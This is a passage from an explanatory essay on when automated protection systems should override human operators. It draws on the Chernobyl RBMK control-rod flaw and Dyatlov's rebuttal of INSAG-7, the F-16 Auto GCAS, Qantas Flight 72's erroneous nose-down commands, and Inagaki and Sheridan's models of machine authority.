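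The instruction for a low margin was also dangerous. If the crew had known at 01:23 that the margin was 8, the rules would have required them to shut down immediately, and the obvious way to do that was AZ-5. They would have needed a different procedure, perhaps inserting the rods gradually or using the 24 short rods that entered from below. In 1977 the chief designer had proposed that these short rods move in automatically during an emergency shutdown, but Unit 4 did not have this feature.

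Steinberg's commission quotes A. K. Kalugin of the Kurchatov Institute, who acknowledged after the accident that "the safety of nuclear power plants cannot be based on instructions". He argued that if a reading passes a safe limit, the reactor must shut down without waiting for the operator. For the RBMK, this would have worked only if the designers had first corrected the design of the control rods.

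### Dyatlov's objections

Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer, drew up the test programme and was in the control room that night. He received a large dose of radiation and spent almost four years in prison. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, Dyatlov (1995) argued that INSAG-7 still placed too little blame on the designers.

INSAG-7 calls the insertion of the control rods at shutdown "probably a decisive contributory factor" and leaves open whether the power had already begun to rise. Dyatlov's main objection is that inserting the rods caused the explosion, rather than just contributing to it. He says that the control room was calm and that an operator pressed the shutdown button because the work was finished. He argues that the result would have been the same if they had cancelled the test at the last moment and shut down the reactor.

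Dyatlov had an obvious motive for giving this account, but much of the other evidence supports it. The records show no rise in power before 01:23:40, and Steinberg also told NEI that the shift supervisor had ordered the shutdown because the tests were complete. In 1991, however, his commission could not establish why the operator pressed the button. The operating rules listed AZ-5 as one way to complete an ordinary shutdown, so operators could use it without an emergency.

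The computer models of the time left more doubt. Three Soviet models all showed the rods raising the power at the bottom of the core, but their estimates of the surge ranged from 3.5 to about 80 times the starting power. None reproduced the high-power alarms within three seconds. Dyatlov points out that the plant recorded events only to the nearest second, so the real interval could have been almost four. That could explain some of the mismatch, but it doesn't settle how large the surge was. The models used different equations and treated the flow of water and steam differently, and small errors in the starting data could change the results greatly. INSAG had reason to be cautious about the exact trigger, though no other explanation fits the records as well.

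Dyatlov also tries to measure the operators' share of the blame. The rules allowed a margin of 15, and it had fallen to 8 without their being able to see it, so he holds them responsible for seven rods. He cites a study in which a change of 25 rods altered the total void effect by 0.5 per cent of reactivity. Seven rods would then account for

0.5 × 7/25 = 0.14 per cent

compared with an existing void effect that he puts at 2.5 to 3 per cent. The missing rods therefore made the void effect only about 5 per cent larger.

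This is a fair answer to the charge that the operators created the void effect. Measurements from before the accident support it, since the effect had reached about 5β in RBMKs with a permitted margin of 26 to 30 rods. But the calculation leaves out how a low margin affected shutdown. According to the Soviet calculations, shutdown was weak with a margin of 15 rods, but with 7 it added power for eight seconds. The operators did not know this, but having only 7 rods may have mattered a great deal.

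Dyatlov adds that crews had seen warnings of the fault before the accident. After some earlier RBMK shutdowns, alarms for high power and fast power rise appeared when the power should have been falling. Nobody could explain them, so operators dismissed them as false. Dyatlov believes there were real surges that the slower recording instruments missed. If he is right, the protection system had already caused power surges, and operators overlooked them partly because they were used to false alarms.

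### What INSAG still held against the operators

INSAG-7 criticises the crew most harshly for changing the test on the spot. The programme called for 700 megawatts. Power fell to 30 megawatts, and the operators brought it back to 200 and went ahead at that level, although the reactor was in a very different condition from the one planned. INSAG thought they should have stopped while someone evaluated the change.

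Dyatlov argues that the rules allowed 200 megawatts and that there was nothing special about 700. He had chosen 700 because he expected to test some safety valves first, which needed a lot of steam. He also denies INSAG's statement that the crew could not reach 700 megawatts again, and says he decided that 200 was enough.

This answers the charge that Dyatlov broke a rule, but not the criticism of his judgement. If the crew could have returned to the planned power, they did not have to run the test at a lower one. Nobody had analysed the reactor's safety at that lower power with so much xenon present, and the operators had little or no experience of controlling it in that state. Steinberg's commission thought the accident might not have happened at 700 megawatts, though it had no calculations to prove this. Dyatlov maintains that the reactor could have exploded at that power too.

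INSAG also criticised the crew for letting the margin fall below 15 on both days, exceeding the permitted flow through some of the pumps, and operating with almost every rod withdrawn. It thought avoiding this last condition should have been second nature to any reactor operator. That is reasonable as a general principle, but operators of the other main Soviet reactor type could safely withdraw their control rods completely. The Chernobyl crew needed to be told that the RBMK was different, and the people who knew this had not told them.

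Even a more cautious crew might not have avoided the accident. Once the rods were out, the natural response to doubts about the test was to shut the reactor down, which could itself have caused the accident. The crew's best chance to avoid it was probably at about 00:28, when the power had collapsed and the operators began to pull out more rods to recover it. Stopping then would have meant accepting a shutdown and postponing the test, perhaps until the next maintenance period.

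### Changes to the RBMK

Soviet engineers announced the main technical changes within a month and a half of the accident, and had fitted most of them to the remaining RBMKs by the time of INSAG-7.

| | April 1986 | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reactivity added if all the cooling water turns to steam | 4–5β | About β |
| Normal margin | 26–30 rods | 43–48 rods |
| Margin at which operators must shut down | 15 rods | 30 rods |
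| Water beneath a withdrawn rod | 1.25 metres | None |
| Time to insert the ordinary rods fully | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Separate fast shutdown rods | None | 24, fully inserted in less than 2.5 seconds |
| Lowest power for steady running | No limit | 700 megawatts |

The plants reduced the void effect by installing 80 to 90 fixed absorbers in each core and keeping more of the control rods inserted. The absorbers occupied fuel channels and captured neutrons, so the plants also began to use more highly enriched uranium. The new fast rods move through gas in channels cooled by a thin film of water, so they do not have to push through a full column of water. They remove more than 2β of reactivity, enough to outweigh the remaining void effect.

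The redesigned rods and the fixed absorbers are the most reliable of these measures, because they work whatever the crew does. Dyatlov was less impressed by the higher margin, because he thought it odd to make a reactor safer by forbidding operators to withdraw rods when nothing physically prevented them from doing so.

The space around the fuel channels remained a weakness. It could originally withstand the steam from only about two burst channels. Engineers increased this to nine or ten at one newly built RBMK and planned to do the same at the others. Steinberg told NEI that nobody had tested the higher figure experimentally.

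The changes also made protection harder to disable. New operating limits forbade crews to bypass the emergency protection while the reactor was at power, and the bypass required two keys. The control room now displayed the margin as a number, which the computer recalculated every five minutes. Plans made in 1986 also included an instrument to trip the reactor automatically when the margin reached its limit, but INSAG-7 lists the display among the completed measures and not the automatic trip.

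## Automatic control in aircraft: F-16 ground-collision avoidance and Qantas Flight 72

Pilots cannot safely stop an aircraft in flight, just as the Chernobyl crew could not safely stop the reactor quickly once they had withdrawn nearly all the control rods. A system that overrides pilots therefore has to keep the aircraft flying. The F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system has saved at least 12 pilots. On 7 October 2008, a different system pushed the nose of Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, down twice during normal cruise, injuring at least 119 people.

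### Why the F-16 needed more than a warning

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. They may faint in a tight turn, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate too long on a target. On its page *Auto GCAS*, Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, cites Air Force figures that attribute 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

The Air Force had tried several warning systems, but Air & Space Forces Magazine cited Burns, whose team worked on the problem, as saying that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. A warning is useless to an unconscious pilot, and a disoriented one may not believe it. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), NASA and Lockheed Martin therefore developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service in late 2014.

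### One recovery, step by step

Skoog, who managed the project for NASA, describes the system in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (2009). The aircraft carries a digital map of ground heights and uses its navigation data to find its place on the map. A computer scans the terrain ahead, divides it into bands by distance and keeps only the highest point in each band, which reduces the landscape to a simple side view.

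The computer also predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The prediction includes a short delay, the recovery and the climb afterwards, and is based on the aircraft's weight, equipment and available thrust. The system does nothing as long as this path clears the terrain comfortably. At the last moment when a recovery would still work, the autopilot takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, so the pilot feels five times their normal weight. The roll comes first because pulling while upside down would steer the aircraft into the ground. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the system returns control to the pilot.

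Lockheed Martin describes a case in which a student training with the Arizona Air National Guard fainted during a high-speed manoeuvre and the F-16 dived towards the ground. Auto GCAS began to roll the aircraft upright, and the student regained consciousness and pulled up harder than the system was.

A simple formula shows how much height a recovery needs. If an aircraft keeps a constant speed *v* and pulls *n* g out of a dive at angle *γ*, it loses a height of

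*h* = (*v*²/*g*) ln[(*n* − cos *γ*)/(*n* − 1)]

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The table applies this to an aircraft at 450 knots, or 232 metres a second, that takes one second to roll upright before a 5-g pull.

| Dive angle | Height lost in the roll (m) | Height lost in the pull (m) | Total (m) | Extra height for a 5-second warning (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 80 | 80 | 160 | 400 |
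| 45° | 160 | 390 | 550 | 820 |
| 70° | 220 | 830 | 1,050 | 1,090 |

In the 20-degree dive, a five-second warning would have to come at 560 metres, although the aircraft could still recover from 160 metres. Pilots attacking ground targets may deliberately fly well below 560 metres, so they would hear the warning on many normal attacks.

### Do no harm, do not impede, prevent collisions

The designers ranked three requirements:

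1. Do no harm. The system may act only if it is reasonably certain not to make things worse.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission. Pilots call an unnecessary recovery a "nuisance fly-up".
3. Prevent collisions.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also ranks avoiding unneeded activations above recovering the aircraft. Power-grid engineers would say the designers put security (not acting when action isn't needed) ahead of dependability (acting when it is). If Auto GCAS fails to act, the pilot is no worse off than in an F-16 without it. If it acts wrongly at low level, it could fly a healthy pilot into another aircraft or expose them to enemy fire. Pilots who expected wrong activations would also want to switch the system off, and would then lose its protection.

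The system waits so long because of the second requirement. Skoog's team measured the margin as "available reaction time", the time between the start of a recovery and the moment when starting one would be too late. They preferred time to distance because the same margin in seconds can correspond to very different heights. At 450 knots, 1.5 seconds corresponds to about 250 metres of height in a 45-degree dive but only 120 in a 20-degree dive.

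A pilot who is awake and aware of the ground will normally have pulled up before the margin gets that small, so if the pilot hasn't acted, something is probably wrong. Suppose pilots fail to pull up in one of every 100,000 low dives. A system that also intervened in 1 per cent of the normal dives would produce about 1,000 nuisance fly-ups for every real rescue. If waiting longer cut the rate to one normal dive in 100,000, there would be about one nuisance fly-up for every rescue. But a late recovery leaves little room for errors in the map, the aircraft's position or the predicted path.

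### What the flight tests found

Engineers had worked on automatic recovery for 22 years before the project that Skoog managed. They had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries in an experimental F-16, with over 40 evaluation pilots. Skoog credits the system with saving the test aircraft in 1995.

For the new project, the team planned to simulate every test dive first. Over smooth terrain, pilots would begin with at least four seconds of reaction time, then reduce it to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds in selected dives. They would stop earlier if the crew became uncomfortable. The programme covered dives of up to 90 degrees, inverted flight and speeds from 200 knots to the aircraft's maximum. By the end of the 2010 demonstration, the team had made more than 2,000 automatic recoveries, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Keeping the warfighter safe*.

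The team also flew low without trying to trigger a recovery, to see whether the system would start one anyway. According to the U.S. Air Force's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*, the last test flight went from Edwards Air Force Base to Death Valley and through the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada. This route was demanding because canyons have high ground close by on both sides. Engineers later adjusted the predicted paths and altitude buffers, partly to reduce unnecessary activations, so the 2010 version probably still had room for improvement.

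Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust in the system depended on whether it avoided nuisance activations and recovered the aircraft much as they would have. Skoog co-wrote the paper, and test pilots know a system much better than most squadron pilots do. But the finding fits the history of the warning systems, which pilots could ignore if they did not trust them.

### Stopping a recovery

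Pilots in the early tests insisted on having final authority over the aircraft, so the team let them override automatic recoveries. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, records that extensive testing and discussions with F-22 test pilots changed that attitude. But according to Airforce Technology, the system in service still lets the pilot stop a recovery at any time, which makes it soft protection in Inagaki's terms.

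An override does little to weaken protection for an unconscious pilot, who cannot use it. The risk is greater with a disoriented pilot, who may feel sure the aircraft is climbing and cancel a needed recovery. But a pilot who knows they are disoriented can start a recovery with a separate function. Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* reports that the version for the F-35A fighter prompts the pilot to act before it takes control.

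### How many it has saved

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Both pages are undated, and parts of Lockheed Martin's were written before mid-2019, so the current total may be higher.

Both organisations helped develop the system and have an interest in its success. Counting a save also means judging what would have happened without the system. This is easy if the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive, but harder if the pilot was awake and might have pulled up a second later. Even so, a dozen saves is a strong result for a system that adds no sensors to the aircraft. AFRL estimates that it can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths in crashes of this kind, so ranking collision prevention third seems to have reduced protection only slightly.

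The U.S. Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in spring 2026, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). In December, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported that Israel would install it on its F-16s. Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that the contract was worth tens of millions of dollars.

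### Flight limits on the A330

The Qantas aircraft, an A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, explains its controls. The pilot moves a small sidestick, which sends electrical signals to computers that move the control surfaces on the wings and tail.

In the usual mode, called "normal law", the computers keep the aircraft within set limits of speed, pitch, bank and g-force, whatever the pilot does with the stick. Engineers call this flight-envelope protection. After certain faults, the computers switch to "alternate law", which removes some of the limits. Further faults lead to "direct law", which removes them all.

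One limit is on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. On an A330 in cruise this is usually 2 to 3 degrees. If it becomes too large, the air stops flowing smoothly over the wing, and the wing loses lift and stalls. The computers lower the nose before the angle gets that large.

### How false data passed the checks

Three units measured the angle of attack, each with its own vane on the outside of the aircraft. For most measurements, the computers used the middle of three values, so a single wrong one had little effect. For the angle of attack, they used the average of units 1 and 2, because the vanes for units 2 and 3 were close together on the right side. If the aircraft slipped sideways, both might be wrong in the same way, and the middle value would then be wrong even if the vane on the left was accurate.

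The computers compared all three values 25 times a second. If the value from unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, the computers ignored the current readings and used the last good result for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected the faulty unit for the rest of the flight.

This worked for almost every kind of error, including a single false spike. But when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted the next readings from units 1 and 2 without comparing them with unit 3. They also suspended their usual limit on how fast the result could change. The computers could therefore accept a false spike if an earlier one, lasting less than a second, had begun 1.2 seconds before it.

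That happened on Flight 72. Unit 1 gave a false angle of 50.6 degrees while unit 2 correctly gave about 2.3, so the computers used

(50.6 + 2.3)/2 ≈ 26 degrees

and responded as if the aircraft were about to stall. Stall protection moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 4 degrees to push the nose down. Another function, which counters a tendency for the nose to rise at high speed, added 6 degrees. When the spike ended, the limit on the rate of change came back into effect and let the false value fall only gradually, which prolonged the command.

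| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:40:26 | Unit 1 starts sending false values |
| 12:40:28 | The autopilot disconnects and the captain takes control |
| 12:42:27 | The nose drops to 8.4 degrees below level. The aircraft loses 690 feet in 23 seconds |
| 12:45:08 | The nose drops again, to about 3.5 degrees below level. The aircraft loses 400 feet in 15 seconds |
| 12:47 | The crew decides to divert to Learmonth, in Western Australia |
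| 13:32 | The aircraft lands |

Having several computers did not prevent the second drop. After the first, two of the three main computers detected internal disagreements and stopped performing some of their functions. The third took over, but it used the same method on the same false data. During the second drop, the accumulating faults switched the aircraft to alternate law, which removed stall protection for the rest of the flight and, in this case, made the aircraft safer.

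### What the pilots could do

The captain promptly pulled back on the sidestick both times, but this had no effect on the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds during the first drop and 2.8 seconds during the second. The controls then responded, and the captain returned the aircraft to its original altitude.

The crew already knew something was wrong. Warnings kept sounding that the aircraft was flying too slowly and too fast, and the captain's speed and altitude readings were fluctuating. The captain flew using the standby instruments and the first officer's display, but this did not change the data reaching the flight computers.

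The crew could have prevented the first drop only by switching off the part of unit 1 that handled air data. The cockpit had a button for this, but the messages indicated a fault in another part of the unit, and no procedure called for pressing it. The ATSB thought it unreasonable to expect most crews to work this out in two minutes. By the time the same fault occurred on another Qantas A330 that December, Airbus had issued new instructions. The crew switched off the air data after 28 seconds, and the nose did not drop.

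### Injuries and findings

The first drop threw people against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were hurt, 12 of them seriously, but nobody died. More than 60 passengers were sitting with their seat belts unfastened. Among people whose position investigators could establish, 7 per cent of those wearing belts needed hospital treatment, compared with 32 per cent of those seated without belts and 52 per cent of those out of their seats.

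The ATSB attributed the accident to a rare fault in unit 1 combined with the gap in the computers' checks. The unit's processor had sometimes labelled the value of one measurement as another and sent it marked as valid. Investigators could not find what triggered this. They thought a software bug or radio interference unlikely, but could not determine whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip.

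The gap dated from the early 1990s, when Airbus redesigned the checks after a flight test exposed a problem with the first version. Airbus had assumed that the design could handle any fault in a single unit, and its safety assessment did not fully consider a unit that sent frequent false spikes.

The accident was the only one of its kind in 28 million flight hours on A330s and the similar A340, a rate of about 3.6 per 100 million hours. The certification guidance allowed up to 10 per 100 million hours for a failure this serious. But a single event gives only a rough estimate, and the true rate could have been several times higher and above that limit. Airbus removed the 1.2-second period and added other checks, and Qantas had the new software on all its A330s by November 2009.

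### Limits a pilot can push through

Under normal law, the A330 has hard limits, which a pilot cannot exceed however hard they push or pull the sidestick. Boeing chose soft limits for the 777. Its controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can exceed it.

Hard limits let a pilot react to sudden danger without judging how close the aircraft is to stalling. A pilot who sees a hill ahead can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will give the steepest climb they allow. In January 2009, this protection helped the captain of US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320 that had lost thrust in both engines, hold the nose up without stalling just before landing on the Hudson River. Hard limits also work when the pilot is confused, whereas a frightened pilot may pull hard enough to override a soft limit.

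The case for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency and sensors can be wrong. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet. The crew recovered by pulling about 5 g, twice the A330's normal limit of 2.5 g, and landed with a badly damaged tail. Under that limit, they would have needed more height to pull out of the dive. However, an Airbus's bank limit might have prevented the roll.

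Being able to push through a soft limit, or use any other override, helps only if pilots understand what is happening soon enough. In 2018 and 2019, an automatic function on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from one angle-of-attack sensor on each. The pilots had switches that could disable the function, but both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

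For stall protection, the accident record is stronger evidence for hard limits than Flight 72 might suggest. The known false activation on the A330 and A340 killed nobody. In June 2009, an Air France A330 lost reliable speed readings over the Atlantic and switched to alternate law, a control mode without full stall protection. Its pilots then stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. The crash also shows the weakness of hard limits, since the computers may have to remove them when the data fail, leaving pilots without protection they are used to having.

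### Data, timing and override

Auto GCAS and the A330's stall protection differ most in how they handle doubtful data. Auto GCAS checks its own data and is meant not to intervene unless a recovery is reasonably certain to help. The A330's computers had more sensors to compare, but after 1.2 seconds they accepted a new reading without checking it.

The flight control computers could have compared the angle of attack with other measurements. In steady flight, an aircraft's path is roughly its pitch minus its angle of attack. With the nose about 2 degrees above level, a true angle of attack of 26 degrees would have meant descending at 24 degrees, or nearly 100 metres a second at cruising speed. The altimeters showed no such descent. The ATSB noted that comparing pitch with angle of attack could have fixed this weakness, but also that every added check makes the software more complex and can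 introduce new errors.

Auto GCAS uses nearly all the time available before it acts, whereas the A330's stall protection acted immediately at 37,000 feet, where there was plenty of height to recover. Below 500 feet, the A330's system waited two seconds to confirm the danger. The designers had good reason to be cautious near the ground, where a false nose-down command would be most dangerous. A two-second wait in both functions at cruising height would probably have prevented the first drop, because the false value stayed high for only about 1.8 seconds. But in a real emergency, the wing might stall during the wait.

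An F-16 pilot can stop an unwanted recovery at any time, but the Qantas captain's sidestick had no effect until the false command ended. A limit that the captain could override might still not have prevented many of the injuries. He reacted quickly, but the nose dropped so suddenly that people without seat belts would probably have hit the ceiling before any pilot could correct it. When a false command can cause harm within a second or two, better checks on the data are likely to help more than an override.

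## Should a human always have the final say?

On Qantas Flight 72, the computers briefly had final authority over the captain. This violates the main rule of human-centred automation, a school of design that developed around airliners in the late 1980s. Inagaki quotes the rule from the researchers David Woods and Charles Billings: "the human must be maintained as the final authority over the automation". Train protection and reactor trips also break this rule whenever they override a person, so either their designers were wrong or the rule has exceptions.

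### The case for the rule

In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) notes that the captain is responsible for the safety of the flight and that American regulations give captains almost unlimited authority to meet that responsibility. Billings treats this as an axiom and draws practical rules from it. Pilots need a steady flow of information to stay involved in the flight, and they can command only if they are involved. They can supervise automation only if it behaves predictably enough for them to notice when it goes wrong.

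Billings also argues that designers cannot foresee everything. Weather changes, and aircraft fail in unexpected ways, as a DC-10 did before its crash at Sioux City in 1989. People are good at picking out a faint signal from noise, reasoning with incomplete information and applying old experience to a new problem. Billings thought computers could do these things only in narrow, well-understood situations, and noted that they also fail unpredictably. Computers are less limited now, but a TPWS receiver or a reactor's trip logic is still simple and responds only to conditions its designers anticipated.

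These arguments are strongest when an emergency is new and develops slowly. The Sioux City crew had about 45 minutes to learn to steer with the engines. A train driver who has missed a red signal has only seconds to respond, in a situation that designers foresaw in detail. The argument from responsibility is weaker still, because the person who will be blamed for a decision is not necessarily the one more likely to get it right.

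Billings accepted part of this. He wanted automation to monitor pilots, because people fail unpredictably too, and he thought designers had to automate tasks too urgent for a person to handle. That leaves open what the machine should do if it detects a mistake and the pilot does not respond.

### Where the machine stops asking

Sheridan's scale of automation shows where the rule stops applying. The version below includes the level that Inagaki and colleagues added.

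| Level | What the computer does | Whose decision takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The human's |
| 2–4 | Lists the options, narrows them down or suggests one | The human's |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | The human's |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a limited time | The computer's, unless the human objects in time |
| 6.5 | Announces the action and carries it out at once | The computer's |
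| 7–9 | Acts first and may inform the human afterwards | The computer's |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the human | The computer's |

Up to level 5, the machine takes no action unless the human approves it. From level 6 onwards, it acts even if the human does not respond, which is useful if the person has fainted but less so if the person is busy with something else.

A system can move between levels of automation. Inagaki described an early version of Auto GCAS that warned the pilot first, and put it at level 4 while the pilot was responding and at level 6 when it took over. A system may also be highly automated in one respect and not in another. The collision avoidance system TCAS, for example, selects a manoeuvre, but the pilot has to fly it. In 2002, two airliners collided over southern Germany after one crew descended despite a TCAS instruction to climb.

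### Inagaki and Sheridan's reply

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argued that machines must sometimes take authority without human permission. They considered car drivers who fail to do something necessary, such as braking when the car ahead slows sharply, and drivers who do something dangerous, such as moving into the path of a faster car.

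In the braking case, a computer first checks the traffic for danger. If it detects any, it checks whether the driver is braking, and it steps in only if the driver is not. Let *h* be the probability that it recognises a real hazard, *b* the probability that it recognises the driver's failure to brake, and *r* the probability that a driver brakes in time after a warning. The chance of preventing an accident is then

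*hb* if the computer brakes

*hbr* if it only warns

Suppose the computer recognises 95 per cent of hazards and 99 per cent of failures to brake, and 70 per cent of drivers respond to a warning in time. Automatic braking would prevent 94 per cent of these accidents, while a warning would prevent 66 per cent.

Warnings and automatic braking produce false alarms equally often because they rely on the same detection. A needless warning only annoys the driver, but needless braking may cause a rear-end collision. The computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more data. This suits automatic braking better, because a late warning leaves the driver too little time to react.

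Lane changes are harder because the computer has to infer what the driver is about to do, perhaps from more frequent glances at the side mirror. If it detects a dangerous lane change, it can warn the driver, make the steering wheel stiffer (soft protection) or briefly ignore the driver's steering (hard protection). Hard protection prevents the most accidents because the driver cannot override it. But if the computer is wrong, hard protection blocks a safe lane change that the driver could still make under soft protection by turning the wheel harder.

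The main result follows almost directly from how Inagaki and Sheridan set up the model. Since *r* cannot exceed 1, braking always prevents at least as many of these accidents as warning does. The model does not subtract the accidents that needless braking causes, so it can't show that automatic braking is safer overall.

It also assumes that the computer's two checks fail independently. That is reasonable for braking, because a sensor on the pedal has little in common with one that monitors the road. But the model uses the same value of *h* whether or not the driver has noticed the hazard. Fog or low sun can hide a stopped car from both the driver and a camera, so the computer would be least reliable when the driver had missed the hazard and needed its help.

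Inagaki and two colleagues had already tested both cases in a driving simulator, with a computer that made no errors. Warnings did not prevent enough accidents, because drivers sometimes disregarded them. Drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but resist one that forbids what they want to do. A penalty brake does what the driver has failed to do. At Three Mile Island, an interlock that kept the emergency cooling running would have stopped operators from doing what they wanted, and they might well have looked for ways round it.

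The law was also an obstacle. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances". Inagaki and Sheridan thought this would rule out automatic intervention if it means that humans must always be in control. An amendment in force since 2016 allows systems that meet international technical rules or that the driver can override or switch off.

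### The rejected take-off

Inagaki's *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (2005) describes a case in which who should have authority changes within seconds. An engine-failure alert goes off while an airliner is accelerating along the runway. Below a speed called V1, the pilot should stop. Above it, too little runway is left to stop, so the pilot should take off on the remaining power.

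The alert may be false, and the pilot may believe it, disbelieve it or hesitate. Inagaki compared the expected losses from leaving the decision to an automatic system, to a pilot who trusts the alert when in doubt, or to a pilot who distrusts it when in doubt. The possible losses were an unnecessary stop, an emergency landing after an inappropriate take-off, and running off the end of the runway after trying to stop too late.

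| When the alert comes | Who should decide |
|---|---|
| Far below V1 | The pilot |
| Near V1, but early enough for a pilot who does not hesitate to stop | Depends on the circumstances |
| So near V1 that only the automatic system could begin stopping in time | Depends on the circumstances |
| Too late for either to begin stopping by V1 | The automatic system |

Suppose V1 is 140 knots and the aircraft gains 4 knots every second. A pilot who needs two seconds to react must get the alert by 132 knots, while a computer that needs half a second can get it as late as 138.

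At low speed, the pilot has time to consider whether the alert is false, and stopping late does little harm. Once it is too late to begin stopping by V1, the only safe choice is to continue, but a hesitant pilot may still try to stop. Between these extremes, where designers most need a general answer, the model gives none because the answer depends on how reliable the sensor and the pilot are.

In theory, a better display could let the pilot keep authority throughout. With a plain "Go" or "Abort" message, the expected losses in the last row of the table would be the same for all three. Inagaki and colleagues tested this in a simulator of a twin-engine aircraft. The message helped people decide correctly, but some still ran off the runway when they had full authority, while nobody did when the computer could take over and continue the take-off.

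### A rule for overruling

The same reasoning works for any protection system. Suppose the machine objects, meaning that it detects danger in what the human is doing. Let *p* be the probability that the human is wrong, given that the machine objects. Let *Y* be the average loss if the machine yields to a human who is wrong, and *O* the average loss if it overrules a human who is right. It should overrule when

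*pY* > (1 − *p*)*O*

or, rearranged, when *p* is greater than *O*/(*O* + *Y*). Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used the same kind of expected-value comparison to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures.

People tend to overestimate *p*, because they confuse it with the machine's accuracy. Suppose drivers make a dangerous mistake on one approach to a signal in 10,000, and the machine detects every mistake but also raises a false alarm on one correct approach in 10,000. It is then right about 99.99 per cent of approaches. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a driver is wrong when it objects:

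*p* = *e*/(*e* + *f*(1 − *e*)) = 0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.0001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.50

where *e* is the rate of mistakes and *f* the rate of false alarms. In a million approaches, the machine objects to about 100 mistakes and to about 100 drivers who are doing nothing wrong. Its objection is therefore no better than a coin toss as evidence that the driver is wrong.

Suppose needlessly stopping a train costs £5,000 in delays, and a missed signal costs £500,000 on average, counting the many that end harmlessly. The machine should then brake whenever *p*, the probability that the train will otherwise pass the signal, is above about 1 per cent. Even if 98 of every 100 interventions were needless, they would cost £490,000 in delays, while the other two would save an average of £1 million.

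In an aircraft near the ground, a needless intervention could kill. If it did twice as much harm on average as failing to correct a pilot's mistake, the machine should leave the pilot in control unless *p*, the probability that the pilot is making a mistake, is above 67 per cent.

| False alarms | *p* | Train | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | Overrule | Yield |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | Overrule | Yield |
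| 1 in 100,000 | 91% | Overrule | Overrule |

The aircraft's designers can therefore justify overruling the pilot only if false alarms are much rarer than pilot mistakes. Auto GCAS keeps false alarms rare by acting very late.

The human's response to a warning also changes *p*. Suppose the machine warns 100 people who are wrong and 100 who are right, and 10 of the first group and 90 of the second insist on continuing. Then 10 per cent of those who insist are wrong. A deliberate objection is therefore evidence that the machine has made a mistake, while silence may mean that the person is unconscious. This supports letting pilots deliberately override a recovery, but it does not support giving train drivers the same freedom, because 10 per cent is still far above the 1 per cent at which braking is worthwhile.

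### Probabilities nobody knows

Designers rarely have the numbers this rule requires. If drivers in the example made mistakes once in 1,000 approaches, *p* would be 91 per cent, and if they made them once in 100,000, it would be 9 per cent. The machine should brake the train in either case, but the right choice for the aircraft depends on which figure is correct. The rule is therefore most useful when one kind of error is far worse than the other, and in that case designers may not need to calculate much.

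False-alarm rates are especially hard to estimate, because tests cover only the faults somebody thought of, as Flight 72 showed. *Three laws good*, a paper by Cook, Simpson and other engineers at BAE Systems, describes a related problem with ships, aircraft and spacecraft. Each control surface that might fail adds to the combinations the software's developers have to check, and checking them all soon becomes unmanageable. Developers then leave the hardest combinations to the human operator.

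This is a more precise form of Billings's argument about the unforeseen. It justifies keeping a way for humans to take over when the machine fails, but not a general right to override the machine, because someone who can override a correct intervention as easily as a false one will sometimes stop a correct one.

### Reliance

People may also become less careful once a machine protects them, so the rate of mistakes may rise after the designer has measured it. In 1999, the Federal Railroad Administration asked for advice on whether PTC would have this effect. In *"Reliance" and "Distraction" Effects in PTC Automation*, Sheridan, Gamst and Harvey (1999) compared PTC with safety improvements on the roads. Drivers went faster as brakes, tyres and roads improved, but deaths per passenger-mile still fell over 50 years, so faster driving had offset only part of the safety gain. Sheridan and his colleagues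 also thought locomotive engineers would be less tempted than drivers to take risks, because an onboard recorder would expose any who broke the rules.

Inagaki reports an experiment that gives more cause for concern. Twenty students drove with adaptive cruise control, which could brake only gently. In seven trials, they received an alert whenever the car ahead braked too hard for the system to handle. In the next trial, the car ahead braked hard but no alert came, and the students responded significantly later. Professional pilots can also come to depend on a backup. Billings found that crews were using altitude alerts and take-off configuration warnings as their main reminders, although designers had meant them only to catch forgotten steps.

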